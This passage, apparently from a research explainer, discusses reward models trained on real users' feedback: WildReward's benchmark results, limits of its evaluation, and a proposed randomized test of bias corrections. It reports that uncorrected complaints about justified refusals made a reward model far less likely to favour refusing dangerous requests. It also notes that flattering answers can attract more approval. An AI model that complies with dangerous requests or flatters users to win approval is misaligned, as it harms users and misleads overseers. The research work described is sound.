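| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard questions | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
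| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward did best on tests that pair a good answer with one that only looks better, perhaps because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Training Llama 3.1 8B with WildReward raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model. With the amount of data held constant, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. This is encouraging for operators with large logs, but adding users doesn't help if those who never react have different opinions.

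The project also showed that a small, systematic error in feedback can change a reward model. Users sometimes complain when an assistant correctly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at preferring justified refusals fell from 90% to 29%, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%. Propensity weights would not have fixed this, because the complaints were honest and the log recorded them.

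Peng and colleagues also tested whether WildReward could predict users' reactions in 948 WildChat exchanges that it had not trained on. It predicted them much better than conventional reward models did. But every exchange in the test had drawn feedback, so the test favours a model that has learned the opinions of people who react, as held-out ratings did in early recommender research. WildReward therefore shows that uncorrected feedback from real users can be useful, but not what a correction would add, because the researchers did not train a corrected version.

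### A test that would count

None of these studies checks a correction against the opinions of users who gave no feedback. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong's customer-service experiment, described earlier, also simulated who would respond. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that observational preference data have inherent limits and recommend targeted interventions. For deployment logs, that would mean asking users what they think and varying what they see.

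A more demanding simulation would be a quick first step. Researchers could let both e1 and e0 depend on tone, so that warm answers attract more thumbs up and fewer thumbs down at the same level of satisfaction. They could then check whether a method correctly ranks two answers to the same prompt when it isn't given the true propensities or a prior centred on them. This would expose the failure in the earlier example of plain and flattering answers, which measures such as R² can hide.

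A test with real users would need an assistant that collects volunteered clicks and also solicits ratings at random. For some requests, the system would write a plain and a warm answer and show one of them at random. The solicited ratings would show which style satisfied more people on each topic, and the operator would keep them out of training and tuning. The researchers would then train several reward models on the same clicks, with the same starting model and tuning effort:

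- one without a correction
- one with propensities based only on recorded features
- one with the correction under test.

If the correction uses some random ratings for calibration, the comparison should include a model that simply adds those ratings to its training data. Otherwise, a gain from better data could be mistaken for a gain from the method. The best correction would be the one whose scores most often rank the styles in the same order as users' ratings.

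The final stage would be a live experiment in which the operator trains one assistant on the corrected reward and another on the uncorrected one, assigns users to them at random, and compares solicited ratings. The operator can't judge the result by clicks, because the corrected assistant might satisfy more people while attracting fewer thumbs up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 80% to 82%, the operator would need about 6,000 ratings for each assistant, or 30,000 rating requests each if one user in five responds. The operator would also have to follow up a sample of the people who refused, since even a small difference between the two groups in who answers could produce a two-point gap.
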